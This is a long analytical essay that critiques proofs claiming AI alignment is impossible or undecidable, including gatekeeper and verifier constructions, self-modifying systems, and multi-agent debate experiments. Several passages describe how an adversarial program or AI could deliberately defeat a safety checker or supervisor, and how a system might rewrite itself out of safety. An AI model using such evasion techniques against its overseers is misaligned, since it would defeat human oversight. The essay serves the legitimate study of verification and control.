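CSER replied to the paper because popular summaries had presented it as a refutation of the whole idea of designing complex AI without unintended consequences. CSER noted that if those summaries were right, research on formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should) would be a waste of money. But CSER's own summary was also too strong. It said Alfonseca and colleagues had concluded that AI safety is impossible for superintelligent systems, when they had concluded only that certainty is impossible.

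Manuel Alfonseca went further in an interview with Yuan (2021) for the technology site Synced. He expected that nobody could fully control an AI as intelligent as a person either, and asked, "Is it possible to control a human being in all circumstances?" The comparison is apt, but it shows how high the standard is, since people employ surgeons and pilots without controlling them in all circumstances.

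### Building instead of inspecting

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proves both an impossibility result and a possibility result about alignment. It assumes that someone has already written a judge, a function J(*i*, *o*) that returns "true" if an AI's output *o* is acceptable for the input *i*. It defines an AI as aligned if its output passes the judge for every input.

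The impossibility half is Rice's theorem again. If a verifier could decide for every AI whether it is aligned, someone could write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, gives an unacceptable output if the verifier calls it aligned, and gives only acceptable outputs otherwise. The verifier would be wrong about this AI.

To show that aligned AI is possible, they start with a finite set of components and operations that people have proved acceptable. Combining these in ways that preserve acceptability yields an endless list of AIs, each aligned by construction. "The keyword here is arbitrary," they write. Builders can restrict themselves to AIs that come with a proof, even though nobody can check every AI that others might submit.

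Their simplest method is a filter. For every input, the builders choose a fallback output that the judge accepts. If the judge rejects the AI's answer, the system outputs the fallback instead. For example, an image classifier might report 1.3 as its confidence that a picture shows a cat, and a filter could change this to 1 to make it a valid probability. The filtered system always passes the judge, provided the original AI always finishes computing.

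That condition explains the reference to halting in the title. One pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, but an agent that calls a network repeatedly until it decides to stop may never finish. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter or some other built-in mechanism that forces the agent into a final state. They also suggest a reward that falls with running time, so that the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds anything the agent could gain.

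They overstate what halting achieves when they write that ensuring it also makes other properties of autonomous systems decidable. This is true if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for their networks with fixed-length inputs, because one could in principle test all 2^*L* cases for *L* input bits. But suppose a program takes any whole number *n*, runs some computation M for *n* steps, and gives an unacceptable answer if M has stopped by then and an acceptable one otherwise. The program halts on every input, but its answers are all acceptable only if M never stops, so deciding whether such a program is aligned is as hard as the halting problem. A filter that blocks unacceptable answers would still make the program safe, which is a good argument for building safety into systems rather than inspecting them for it.

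The word "aligned" is as suspect here as in Roko's proofs. A machine that always gives the fallback output is provably aligned but does nothing useful, and a provably aligned machine may be dangerous if the judge is bad. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty and that halting doesn't solve alignment. Their proof therefore shows that people who already have a computable standard can build systems that meet it, provided the standard always leaves an acceptable option.

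A paper's title can present the same theorem as good or bad news. The preprint by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) was called *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, with the subtitle "Machines that Halt". In the title of the version published in *Scientific Reports*, the halting machines come first and "resolve" the undecidability, although the abstract is the same. The encyclopedia entry *Outer alignment* covers both the undecidability and the halting machines, but it lists constitutional classifiers, trained filters that block harmful outputs, among provably aligned architectures. Melo and colleagues say that such learned methods resemble their filter but lack provable guarantees.

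### A machine that rewrites itself

Systems that change their own code raise a further difficulty. In *The Undecidability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) calls restricting AIs to finite, halting designs a "false refuge". He defines AGI as a system that can express every computable function, and in the longer version of the paper he adds that it modifies itself. Despite the title, he says the barrier is our inability to verify an aligned state, "not the impossibility of an aligned state".

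Gumbau Mezquita's argument against the finite refuge uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. He infers that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite hardware and environments. He also states that an exhaustive search would settle the question for any specific, fixed finite structure. Someone about to switch on a machine needs a certificate for that machine, which such a search could in principle provide. This is also consistent with the position of Melo and colleagues, who never claimed to verify every possible system.

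An exhaustive search may be too slow to be practical. Gumbau Mezquita compares it to chess, which is finite but has about 10^44 positions. He shows that some safety requirements would be intractable to check, given a standard assumption in complexity theory, and notes that others may not be. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) finds that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, so any method that is always correct will be impractically slow on some networks unless P = NP. Gumbau Mezquita combines these limits into a trilemma in which no universal verifier can be all three of sound (never passing an unsafe system), complete (passing every safe one) and fast. A builder willing to reject some safe systems can give up completeness.

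He also applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether a self-modifying system stays safe. A safe system may rewrite itself into an unsafe one, and no algorithm can determine in advance, for every system, whether its safety will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only "Narrow AI" can be certified safe forever. But he uses "narrow" to mean that a system's behavior has stopped changing, so a fixed program that outperformed every human at everything would count as narrow, even though it would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

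A system can also remain safe while its behavior keeps changing. Suppose a chess program can rewrite the part that chooses moves but not the routine that rejects illegal ones. We can prove before its first rewrite that it will never make an illegal move, even if it improves for years. Gumbau Mezquita allows for such cases when he says that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the permitted changes. He correctly objects that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement, but he doesn't show that the loss would keep such a system from becoming superintelligent.

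He also argues that appointing a supervisor doesn't help. To audit an AGI, he says, the supervisor must be able to represent everything the AGI might do, so it must be an AGI too and needs a supervisor of its own. Nobody has certified the top supervisor, however many levels we add. But his theorem assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, and a supervisor doesn't have to rewrite itself to represent everything the AGI might do. A supervisor that doesn't rewrite itself stops the regress. It need not be powerful if the AGI has to supply a proof that each action is safe, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita lists this arrangement among the practical options, noting that the AGI would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

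Another of his theorems shows that for any verifier that judges a system only by a limited set of observed responses, there is a system that behaves perfectly on the inputs tested and badly on all others. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. The theorem doesn't apply to verifiers that read the code. They can sometimes prove a fact about infinitely many inputs at once, as with the interpreter that skips HarmHumans(). Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether any actual system falls into the gaps he describes is an empirical question.

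### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

Pérez-Acle states the scope of his theorem much more clearly, and his title includes the quantifier "every." He imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who may read and run them for as long as he likes. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for programs he may admit and another for programs he must refuse, and each verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

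Pérez-Acle considers three rules. In the table, "yes" means some procedure eventually confirms every case of that kind and confirms no others.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos comes in | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
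| Any of these rules, judged within a time limit | Yes | Yes |

If a program is forbidden to open a safe, a record of its run can prove that it broke the rule, since nothing it does later can undo the violation, but a record in which the safe is still closed can't prove that the program will never open it. In general, for rules about visible behavior, evidence can confirm every case of compliance, or every violation, only if a finite record of what the program did is enough to settle each one. A rule such as "publish a signed statement before acting" is therefore easier to certify than a rule with "never" or "always eventually" in it.

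This is still a limit on covering every program. Many programs never open the safe for reasons anyone can check, such as containing no instruction to do so. But any sound rulebook the gatekeeper uses will fail to certify infinitely many harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe and the rulebook would be wrong. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so it never opens the safe and is harmless. The program is longer than the rulebook's checking code by only a small, fixed amount.

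A time limit makes every question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But any gatekeeper who always answers well before the deadline will be wrong about some program, because a program can run the gatekeeper's check on itself and then do the opposite of what the check predicts. Finite memory also helps in principle, but it may be useless in practice because a machine with just 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, and a checker that is always right could need about that many steps.

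Fortunately, the gatekeeper doesn't have to classify everything. Let O be the programs he must admit and P all the programs he may admit. He needs a checkable set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

His list then includes everything he must admit and nothing forbidden. Whether a suitable A exists depends on how much he must admit. If he only has to admit programs that load a number and return it, he can recognize them from their text, but if O is the whole of P, he faces the original problem again. The eBPF verifier already works this way. It checks extension programs before they run in an operating system's kernel and admits only those it can prove safe.

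Pérez-Acle also measured how often the obstruction arises. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and compared short test runs with the true answers where he could establish them. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, 8-step tests missed 30.2%, 16-step tests missed 2.9%, and 32-step tests missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

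He also tested eight gatekeepers, each on a program written to defeat it. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole time limit was right. The other seven, including one that ran programs for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong at all eight time limits he tried. The program based on Goldbach's conjecture passed every test up to a million steps.

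So the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, at least among short random programs. Programs that an AI writes for a purpose are not random, and Pérez-Acle doesn't claim to have estimated how real agents behave. He also notes that his forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm. The simulations refute the idea that undecidability makes ordinary programs unpredictable. They are less reassuring about an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper, because it could write the troublesome programs deliberately.

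### How arbitrary is a learning machine?

Defenders of the impossibility proofs can reply that distinguishing arbitrary from particular programs helps engineers more than it helps anyone facing a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated and rejected the proposal to restrict the class of programs. They argued that verification works for narrow tasks such as scheduling trains, but that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They thought this was unavoidable if we want it to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

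The reply is stronger for a general-purpose learner, because nobody writes its behavior line by line with a proof in mind. Training selects whatever internal machinery performs well, and much of it may have no explanation that people can follow. If the learner also writes and runs its own programs, it may resemble an arbitrary program of unknown origin more than a carefully designed train scheduler. Melo and colleagues add that agents with more loops and more freedom to run their own code can more easily escape the limits that would make them checkable.

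CSER answered part of this argument in 2021. An AI could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people care about aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing what to calculate. A language that can express every program can also express simple ones, so using such a language doesn't make a program hard to check.

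This answer removes the logical impossibility but doesn't make verification easy. A trained network is one finite object, and theorems about all programs don't imply that it has no proof of safety. But even if a proof exists, it may be far too long for anyone to find, and people may be unable to state precisely what it should prove. A cautious gatekeeper could refuse every system submitted without a proof. The defenders' best case is that no system capable enough to count as a superintelligence would then be approved. That may be true, but it depends on how learning machines work and how good people become at verifying them, which neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's can settle.

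## One theorem published under two sets of names

Melo and colleagues retitled their paper to put the other half of the result first, but they kept the theorem's terms. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) changed their theorem's terms, in effect carrying out the substitution check on their own paper. They first posted it in September 2025 as *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, and its main theorem was that a safe and trusted AI can't be an AGI. In May 2026 they revised it as *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which also appears in the proceedings of FORC 2026, a symposium on responsible computing. The theorem now is that an accurate and trusted AI can't be a human-level reasoning system.

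### The definitions side by side

Both versions concern a system that receives an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know".

| What the definition requires | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The system never makes a false claim, though it may abstain | Safe | Accurate |
| People assume that the system has this property | Trusted | Trusted by H, a set of people |
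| The system can solve every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution | AGI | Human-level reasoning |
| The system's answers match the true probabilities to within 0.25 | Calibration-safe | Calibrated |

Naming the set H makes it clearer that trust is a fact about particular people, who may trust an inaccurate system or not trust an accurate one.

The May version also has a new section that extends the theorem from whether a program stops to other properties of its behavior, including whether it ever enters a state that someone has labeled harmful. The discussion now refers to money spent on "accurate or reliable human-level reasoning" instead of "safe AGI or superintelligent systems". The word "safety" still appears in the keywords and in a remark that accuracy is closely related to safety in some situations.

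Both versions acknowledge that the result does not apply to looser definitions. The May version adds that systems meeting those definitions could still be useful in many practical applications.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose the system, A, checks whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they stop on every input. A may output "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". This task is related to the halting problem, so no checker can classify every program correctly, but A can output "don't know" for the hard cases.

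In the simplest version of the proof, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program much like the one in Turing's proof. This program, G, runs A on G's own text and then follows two rules:

- If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever.
- If A outputs anything else, G stops at once.

If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever and that output is false. An accurate A therefore never outputs "well-behaved", so G always stops, which makes it well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would then also be false, so A has to output "don't know".

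Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops. A can't output the same conclusion without making it false. People can therefore solve an instance that A can't, so A isn't a human-level reasoning system.

The full proof doesn't assume that A always finishes or always gives the same answer. In this version, G takes two inputs, a program P and a trace T, which is a step-by-step record of A examining P. G checks whether T is a genuine record that ends with A classifying P as well-behaved. If so, G runs P on (P, T) and returns P's output with "Not" in front. Otherwise, G stops. If A is accurate, G runs only programs that stop, so G stops on every input.

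Suppose some genuine trace T* ended with A classifying G as well-behaved. If we gave G the pair (G, T*), it would run itself on that same pair and return its own output with "Not" in front. No string equals itself with three letters added, so T* can't exist. The argument also covers randomized systems, because any answer A gives with nonzero probability appears in some trace.

### What trust contributes

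In the simple case, nobody needs to trust A, and A doesn't need to be accurate. Anyone with a copy of A can run it on G and use its output and the two rules to prove what G will do, while A itself either misclassifies G or abstains. So no AI that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question can meet the definition of human-level reasoning. This includes any AI run with a fixed random seed and a time limit.

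Trust matters in the full version, where G must stop on infinitely many inputs and nobody can watch all the runs. What people can prove there is a conditional:

if A is accurate, then G stops on every input.

To conclude that G stops on every input, people need the premise that A is accurate, which they accept because they trust A. Panigrahy and Sharan allow that trust to come from a proof, from testing or from both. A proof of A's accuracy gives people an unconditional proof about G, but if they rely on testing alone, their conclusion depends on an unproved premise. Mathematicians usually call such a result conditional, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan count the instance as provably solvable.

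If A can write proofs, it could print the conditional too. It couldn't go on to classify G as well-behaved, because that answer would make G loop. But a second AI, B, that assumes A is accurate could classify G correctly, since G runs A and not B. B can't classify some other program, though A may be able to. So the theorem's distinction is between an accurate system and any person or other machine that assumes the system is accurate, not between people and machines.

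Developers could retrain A to answer correctly about G. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that this produces a new system, A′, which fails in the same way on a new version of G that refers to A′.

### Plans, networks and probabilities

A planning problem consists of states, moves between them, a start and a goal. The planning system, A, must find a sequence of moves that reaches the goal or show that there is none. We can turn any running program into a planning problem by treating each snapshot of the program as a state, each step of its execution as a move, and stopping as the goal. The proof uses a program that runs A to find out whether the program itself will run forever. The program stops if A answers yes and loops forever otherwise. A yes would therefore be wrong, so an accurate A never gives that answer, the program never stops, and no plan reaches the goal. People who trust A to be accurate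 can prove that no plan exists, but A can't prove it.

Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether there is a route between two points in a finite network. A search will always settle this eventually, so the theorem concerns running time. For any T, there is a network of size T for which A must output "don't know" if it runs for much less than T steps, even though a short proof shows that there is no route. If T is a trillion, a machine that performs a billion steps per second needs about 17 minutes to settle a question that a person who trusts the machine can settle with a one-paragraph proof.

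The calibrated version allows some error. If A outputs "halts" with probability *p*, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*. The program that defeats A runs A on the program's own text many times to estimate *p*. It loops forever if the estimate is above one half and halts if the estimate is below.

If A outputs "halts" 80% of the time, the program has at most a 1% chance of halting, far outside the margin. If A outputs "halts" 30% of the time, the program has at least a 99% chance of halting, also outside the margin. At exactly 50%, the estimate rarely settles, so the program halts at most 10% of the time. The only possibility left is that A never outputs "halts", although the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

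The paper concludes that A must abstain every time. That slightly overstates the result, because the margin would still let A output "does not halt" about a quarter of the time. Even with this correction, A still can't give the right answer.

This definition is stricter than the usual meaning of "calibrated". A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and one unusual day won't change that. Under the paper's definition, the margin must hold for each program, so a single program written to defeat the system makes it uncalibrated.

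### The comparison with Lucas and Penrose

Philosophers had already used Gödel's theorem to argue that people can do something machines can't. In 1961, J. R. Lucas argued that for any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic, there is a sentence that the machine can't prove but a person can see is true. He concluded that minds aren't machines. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

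According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there is wide consensus that Lucas's and Penrose's arguments fail. Gödel's theorem shows only that a machine's Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent. Lucas's argument therefore requires that people can always tell whether a machine is consistent, which is highly implausible. Penrose's version relies on a similar premise about people, which a summary quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* gives as "I know that I am sound". Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, argues that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that minds aren't machines, and notes that Gödel agreed.

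Panigrahy and Sharan explicitly distinguish their claim from Lucas's. Their theorem covers only systems that are accurate and that people assume to be accurate, and they don't argue that people can outdo every machine or that human reasoning is superior in general. Lucas needed people to recognize that a machine was consistent, whereas this theorem assumes the corresponding fact about A. That assumption makes the proof valid, but it also leaves the theorem compatible with people being machines, so the theorem doesn't support the conclusion that made Lucas's argument famous.

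The simple version also avoids an objection that Paul Benacerraf raised against Lucas in 1967. He pointed out that one must understand a machine well to write its Gödel sentence, and that a machine as complicated as a human mind might be beyond our understanding. But G only has to run A, so whoever writes G needs a copy of A and doesn't have to know how A works.

Another reply to Lucas also applies to the new theorem. In 1962, Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that either Lucas is inconsistent or the sentence is a truth he can't assert. Other people can easily assert it, but if being unable to assert such a truth is a limitation, people have it too.

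### One missed instance

The same trick works on a human expert who never makes a false claim about a program, because she abstains whenever she is unsure, and whose colleagues rightly trust her. Someone designs a procedure whose first step is to phone her and ask whether the procedure will ever finish. If she says yes, it runs forever, and if she gives any other answer, it stops. She can't say yes without being wrong, but her colleagues can work out that the procedure will stop.

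So there is an instance that other people can easily solve and the expert can't. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to her, because it requires a system defined by a program, but she fails the definition of human-level reasoning even though she is human.

She would also fail it without the telephone call. The definition requires solving every instance for which some human has a provably correct solution, so she would have to match every mathematician and engineer in their own specialties. Nobody has ever done that, so the definition fails the trivial-case check.

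Panigrahy and Sharan defend their strict standard with an analogy to chess. They say a supposedly human-level system would arguably be missing some part of human cognition if it struggled with positions that most players could easily solve. They note that strong chess engines still misjudge some positions that experts find easy, and attribute this to the engines' narrow approach. The argument is reasonable for ordinary chess positions but much weaker for G, because G's behavior depends on A's answer. A's failure on G doesn't show a gap in its understanding, any more than the expert's failure shows one in hers.

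Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in "virtually all" domains, so one missed program wouldn't disqualify a machine. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) likewise doesn't require success on every instance, because it defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget. An odd program then matters only as much as the distribution weights it. By the paper's own undecidability theorem, no procedure can determine for every admissible agent whether it is an AGI in this sense. The theorem limits what people can certify, but it doesn't prevent an agent from being an AGI.

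Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They reply, fairly, that Gödel's and Turing's results also concerned worst cases and still identified real limits. They also suggest, more speculatively, that it may not be implausible for a program to call the AI system examining it when such systems have general-purpose abilities. This seems right, since programmers already write software that calls AI models. But an ordinary program isn't designed to do the opposite of what the model predicts, and when someone deliberately writes one that is, a checker can abstain.

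### Accurate systems that do harm, and safe ones that err

The September version defined a system as safe if it made no false claims. Under that definition, an AI could give a murderer his victim's correct address, write accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, or shut down a hospital's power without claiming anything, and still be safe. A system that always outputs "don't know" is also safe, like Yudkowsky's sponge.

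A system that is safe in the ordinary sense can also make false claims. Suppose A mistakenly classifies G as well-behaved. A is then unsafe by the September definition, but the only consequence is that a pointless program runs until someone stops it. The definition fits AI safety best when people act on an answer and an error could kill someone, as when a doctor relies on a wrong diagnosis.

The theorem therefore fails the rival-meaning check. If "safe" means unlikely to cause serious harm and "AGI" means at least as capable as people across nearly all tasks, the proof doesn't rule out a safe AGI that outputs "don't know" when someone asks it about G. This holds even if the AI never makes a false claim and everyone trusts it. The AI could also be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

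The September title also suggests that developers could have AGI if they gave up safety or trust. But the simple version of G shows that a system that always finishes and gives consistent answers fails the definition of AGI even if it is unsafe.

The new section on harmful states is closer to the usual concerns of AI safety. Here A checks whether programs are harmless, and the troublesome program works like the one Pérez-Acle wrote to defeat a rulebook, doing harm only if A certifies it. The theorem adds that people who trust A can prove the program harmless. If A always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself, it will fail to certify one harmless program, which is the mistake we would want a cautious checker to make.

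### What the names change

The new names fit the definitions better. "Accurate" is close to what the definition requires, although people often call a source accurate when it makes occasional mistakes. "Human-level reasoning" is still misleading, because no human reasons at that level. Redefining "safe" needed far more justification than redefining "accurate" does, by Aberdein's standard for redefining a familiar word.

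The change of names hardly affected the mathematics. In the May version, the proof about calibrated systems still twice describes A as not "calibration safe", a term the revised paper no longer defines. This slip doesn't damage the proof, because every step depends on the numerical condition rather than its name.

The names matter much more to someone deciding what to think about AI. The September title could lead a reader to believe that nobody can build a safe AGI that people have good reason to trust. The May title suggests a narrower lesson, that a system that never makes a false claim must sometimes abstain on questions that people who trust it can answer. The narrower lesson is closer to what the theorem proves, and reaching the broader conclusion would require a separate argument.

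## Claims that perfect or certain alignment is impossible

Panigrahy and Sharan's definitions disqualify a system for a single false claim or a single missed problem. Other writers set an equally strict standard for alignment itself, arguing that it is impossible because no AI can be perfectly aligned or because nobody can be certain that an AI is aligned. But people rarely demand perfection or certainty from anything else they rely on, and even Yudkowsky, despite his pessimism, doesn't ask for either.

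### From unsettled outputs to inevitable misalignment

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues announce "a mathematical proof of the inevitability of misalignment" in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, April 2026). They propose to manage misalignment by running many AI agents with different goals, so that the agents keep one another in check.

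*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, a 2025 preprint, calls "perfect alignment", "forced alignment" and "full controllability" unattainable without stating what would count as any of them. It describes the alignment problem as designing AI that acts consistently with human values, but a theorem about perfect alignment needs a definition of perfect alignment. The preprint also describes AGI as a hypothetical system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, but the proof doesn't use this description. It uses computational universality, the ability to run any program, which the preprint assumes an AGI would need.

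Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. An AGI must be computationally universal. A system confined to Presburger arithmetic (whole numbers with addition but no multiplication) is predictable but too limited to be generally intelligent.
2. By Gödel's theorem, a universal AI working within a formal system will meet statements that are true but that the system can't prove.
3. The AI must then rely on heuristics or outside data, so its behavior may be unpredictable.
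4. Anyone who constrains the AI does so from a larger formal system, which is also incomplete. No finite stack of controllers can therefore guarantee full predictability.
5. By Turing's theorem, no procedure can decide for every AI agent whether its outputs will settle down.
6. Steering an AI is impossible for the same reason, so misalignment is inevitable.

The preprint also credits Gregory Chaitin, who showed that a formal system can't prove any specific string to be more complex than a certain limit. The argument doesn't use his result, and a related measure of complexity appears only in the experiments.

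Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Suppose a program looks for a proof that a plan is safe, gives up after ten seconds, and asks a person what to do. We can predict that it will respond to an unprovable statement by asking. Chess programs rely on heuristics in most positions because they can't calculate who would win, but anyone can find out a program's next move by running an identical copy under the same conditions.

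Step 5 rests on a proof that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*. They imagine an agent that simulates a program M. The agent's outputs settle on a constant value if M stops and keep changing if it never does. A procedure that could tell, for every such agent, whether its outputs settle would therefore solve the halting problem.

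This is valid, but settling down isn't alignment. Suppose the agent's only possible outputs are "Good morning" and "Good evening". It alternates between them while M runs and sticks to "Good morning" if M stops. There is no general method for telling whether agents like this will settle down, but none of them can do anything worse than give the wrong greeting. Conversely, an agent that answers every question with the same recipe for poison has settled down but isn't aligned.

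The supplement then extends the result from this specially built agent to "any LLM [large language model] AI agent". This repeats the confusion between "every" and "any particular" in the proofs from the halting problem. For many real systems, it is easy to tell whether the outputs have settled. If developers stop training a model and switch off its memory and random sampling, it will normally give the same output for the same input, so its outputs have already settled.

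Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues count unpredictable behavior as misaligned. Under the substitution check, "misalignment is inevitable" therefore becomes "no procedure can tell, for every agent, whether its outputs will settle down". People would also be inevitably misaligned by that standard, because they can run any program by hand.

The meaning of "misalignment" changes again in the preprint's remedy, where the word "in this context" refers to a diversity of competing AI systems with different objectives. A company could achieve this diversity by buying from several suppliers, without a defect in any one system. The preprint also describes AI as unlikely to develop any intention of harming humanity, and human misuse as the main danger. Someone who took "inevitable misalignment" in the ordinary sense would expect the opposite view.

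### Ten debates between models

To test their remedy, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had models debate ten ethical questions, on subjects such as euthanasia, factory farming and universal basic income. In one set of debates, commercial models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok argued with a human expert in AI ethics, whose job was to provoke them. In the other, open models argued among themselves, and the researchers prompted two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to provoke the others.

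The models took turns and could remember the last ten comments. The provocateurs stepped in 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through. A debate ended after 50 comments or 45 minutes, or earlier if the models began repeating themselves. This produced 1,029 comments, which the researchers scored for stability of opinion:

stability = 0.4 × meaning + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × emotional tone.

Each term measures how similar a comment is to earlier ones. When a model's score fell below a threshold, the researchers counted a change of opinion. They attributed the change to a provocateur if the provocateur's comments were close enough in time and content.

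The commercial models' comments formed at most five clusters of similar meaning, while the open models' comments formed more than twelve. Commercial models rarely changed their opinions, but open models often did, mostly under the influence of the two provocateurs. The researchers concluded that open models form a more diverse group, which is less likely to converge on something harmful.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the line-ups differed in more than the type of model. The researchers acknowledge that the commercial models faced one human provocateur, while the open models faced two machines. The stability score is also a loose measure of opinion, since it falls when a model makes the same point in a different tone or a more complex way.

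The experiment measured variety, and the researchers inferred resilience from it. In the results they report, no agent attempts a harmful action that the others have to stop. The provocateurs also pushed the open models toward riskier positions on topics such as euthanasia. Any persuasion that lets agents correct a model's bad ideas can probably also give it new ones.

The supplement supports the remedy with a calculation. If *n* agents behave independently and each turns harmful with probability *q*, the chance that all of them do is *q*^*n*, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. With ten agents and a 10% chance each, that chance is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one turns harmful is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so the remedy depends on whether the remaining agents can stop the harmful ones. The agents also may not be independent. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves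 suggest that the commercial models gave similar answers because they shared biases in their training data.

The debates don't bear on the theorem, which concerns what arbitrary programs do in unlimited time. It would still be true if every model had agreed in the first minute, so 45 minutes of disagreement can't confirm it. If anything, the debates count against the researchers' practical conclusion that attempts to enforce uniform alignment are "futile", because the commercial models stayed within their developers' guardrails while an expert tried to provoke them.

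### What the university announced

King's College London, where senior author Hector Zenil works, publicized the paper in *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026). According to the press release, an AI powerful enough to count as AGI will inevitably explore behaviors that people didn't predict or plan for, "making perfect guaranteed alignment impossible". The word "guaranteed" makes this claim more careful than the paper's abstract, because undecidability threatens guarantees. The journal's significance statement, a summary for general readers, calls perfect alignment "mathematically unattainable" and doesn't mention guarantees.

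The press release still treats unplanned behavior as a failure of alignment, but people can welcome behavior that nobody predicted, such as a doctor's discovery of a new treatment.

The university also overstated the experiment. It announced that the commercial models' rigidity "made them harder to correct if already off course". In the preprint, the researchers suggested only that this could happen, and they don't report a debate in which a commercial model started off course and others tried to correct it.

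### Safe policies with no volume

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, also makes perfection the standard, but states it exactly. A policy is a rule π that gives an output for every input *x*, and a function H scores how undesirable each output is. The policy is perfectly safe if

H(π(*x*)) = 0 for every input *x*.

Yao presents five "pillars of impossibility". The most striking is a theorem that the safe policies have measure zero, where a machine would not count as safe if it gave even one slightly rude reply among trillions.

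Measure extends the ideas of length, area and volume to complicated sets. A set of points on a line has measure zero if we can cover it with intervals whose total length is as small as we like. A single point has measure zero, and so does the set of all fractions between 0 and 1. We can list the fractions and cover the first with an interval of length *e*/2, the second with one of length *e*/4, the third with one of length *e*/8, and so on. The lengths add up to *e*, which we can make as small as we like, even though every stretch of the line between 0 and 1 contains infinitely many fractions.

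A number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction. Yao reasons similarly about neural networks, whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. He estimates that for a network with a million parameters, finding the safe policies by sampling would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts.

But developers find policies by training a network, repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce an error, rather than by sampling at random. Suppose a network has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and its error is *x*² + *y*². The error is zero only when both parameters are zero, and that single point has measure zero in the plane. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a step size of 1/4, each step halves both *x* and *y*, so wherever the network starts, after 20 steps it is less than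 a millionth of its original distance from the perfect point.

Yao tries to cover training with another theorem, which states that a typical training path never touches the safe set. He assumes that the set is extremely thin and that typical paths miss thin sets. The second assumption is reasonable for paths unrelated to the set, but not for paths directed toward it. The path in the example never touches its target either, but it gets arbitrarily close.

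He defends the assumption of thinness by saying that many safety constraints together leave very little room. That is true of constraints that fix an exact value, since requiring *x* = 3 reduces a plane to a line, but most safety rules set limits instead. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour allows a range of speeds, and several such limits can still leave a region with plenty of volume.

The policies that people have trained also form a set of measure zero, because there are only finitely many of them. The same is true of all the parameter settings a computer could ever hold, because it stores each parameter in a limited number of bits. Every training run therefore ends in a set of measure zero, so a set's having measure zero doesn't show that training can't reach it.

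### The theorem is also false

Yao's measure-zero theorem is meant to cover all networks built from ReLUs, the simple functions that took over from sigmoids. Consider a tiny network with input *x* and output

*b* + *v* × ReLU(*wx* + *c*),

attached to a machine that does something dangerous only when the output is positive. A ReLU never returns a negative number. So if *b* and *v* are both negative, the output is always negative and the machine is safe for every input, whatever *w* and *c* are. If we chose the signs of the parameters by tossing coins, a quarter of all settings would be safe. The machine is useless, but the theorem doesn't require usefulness.

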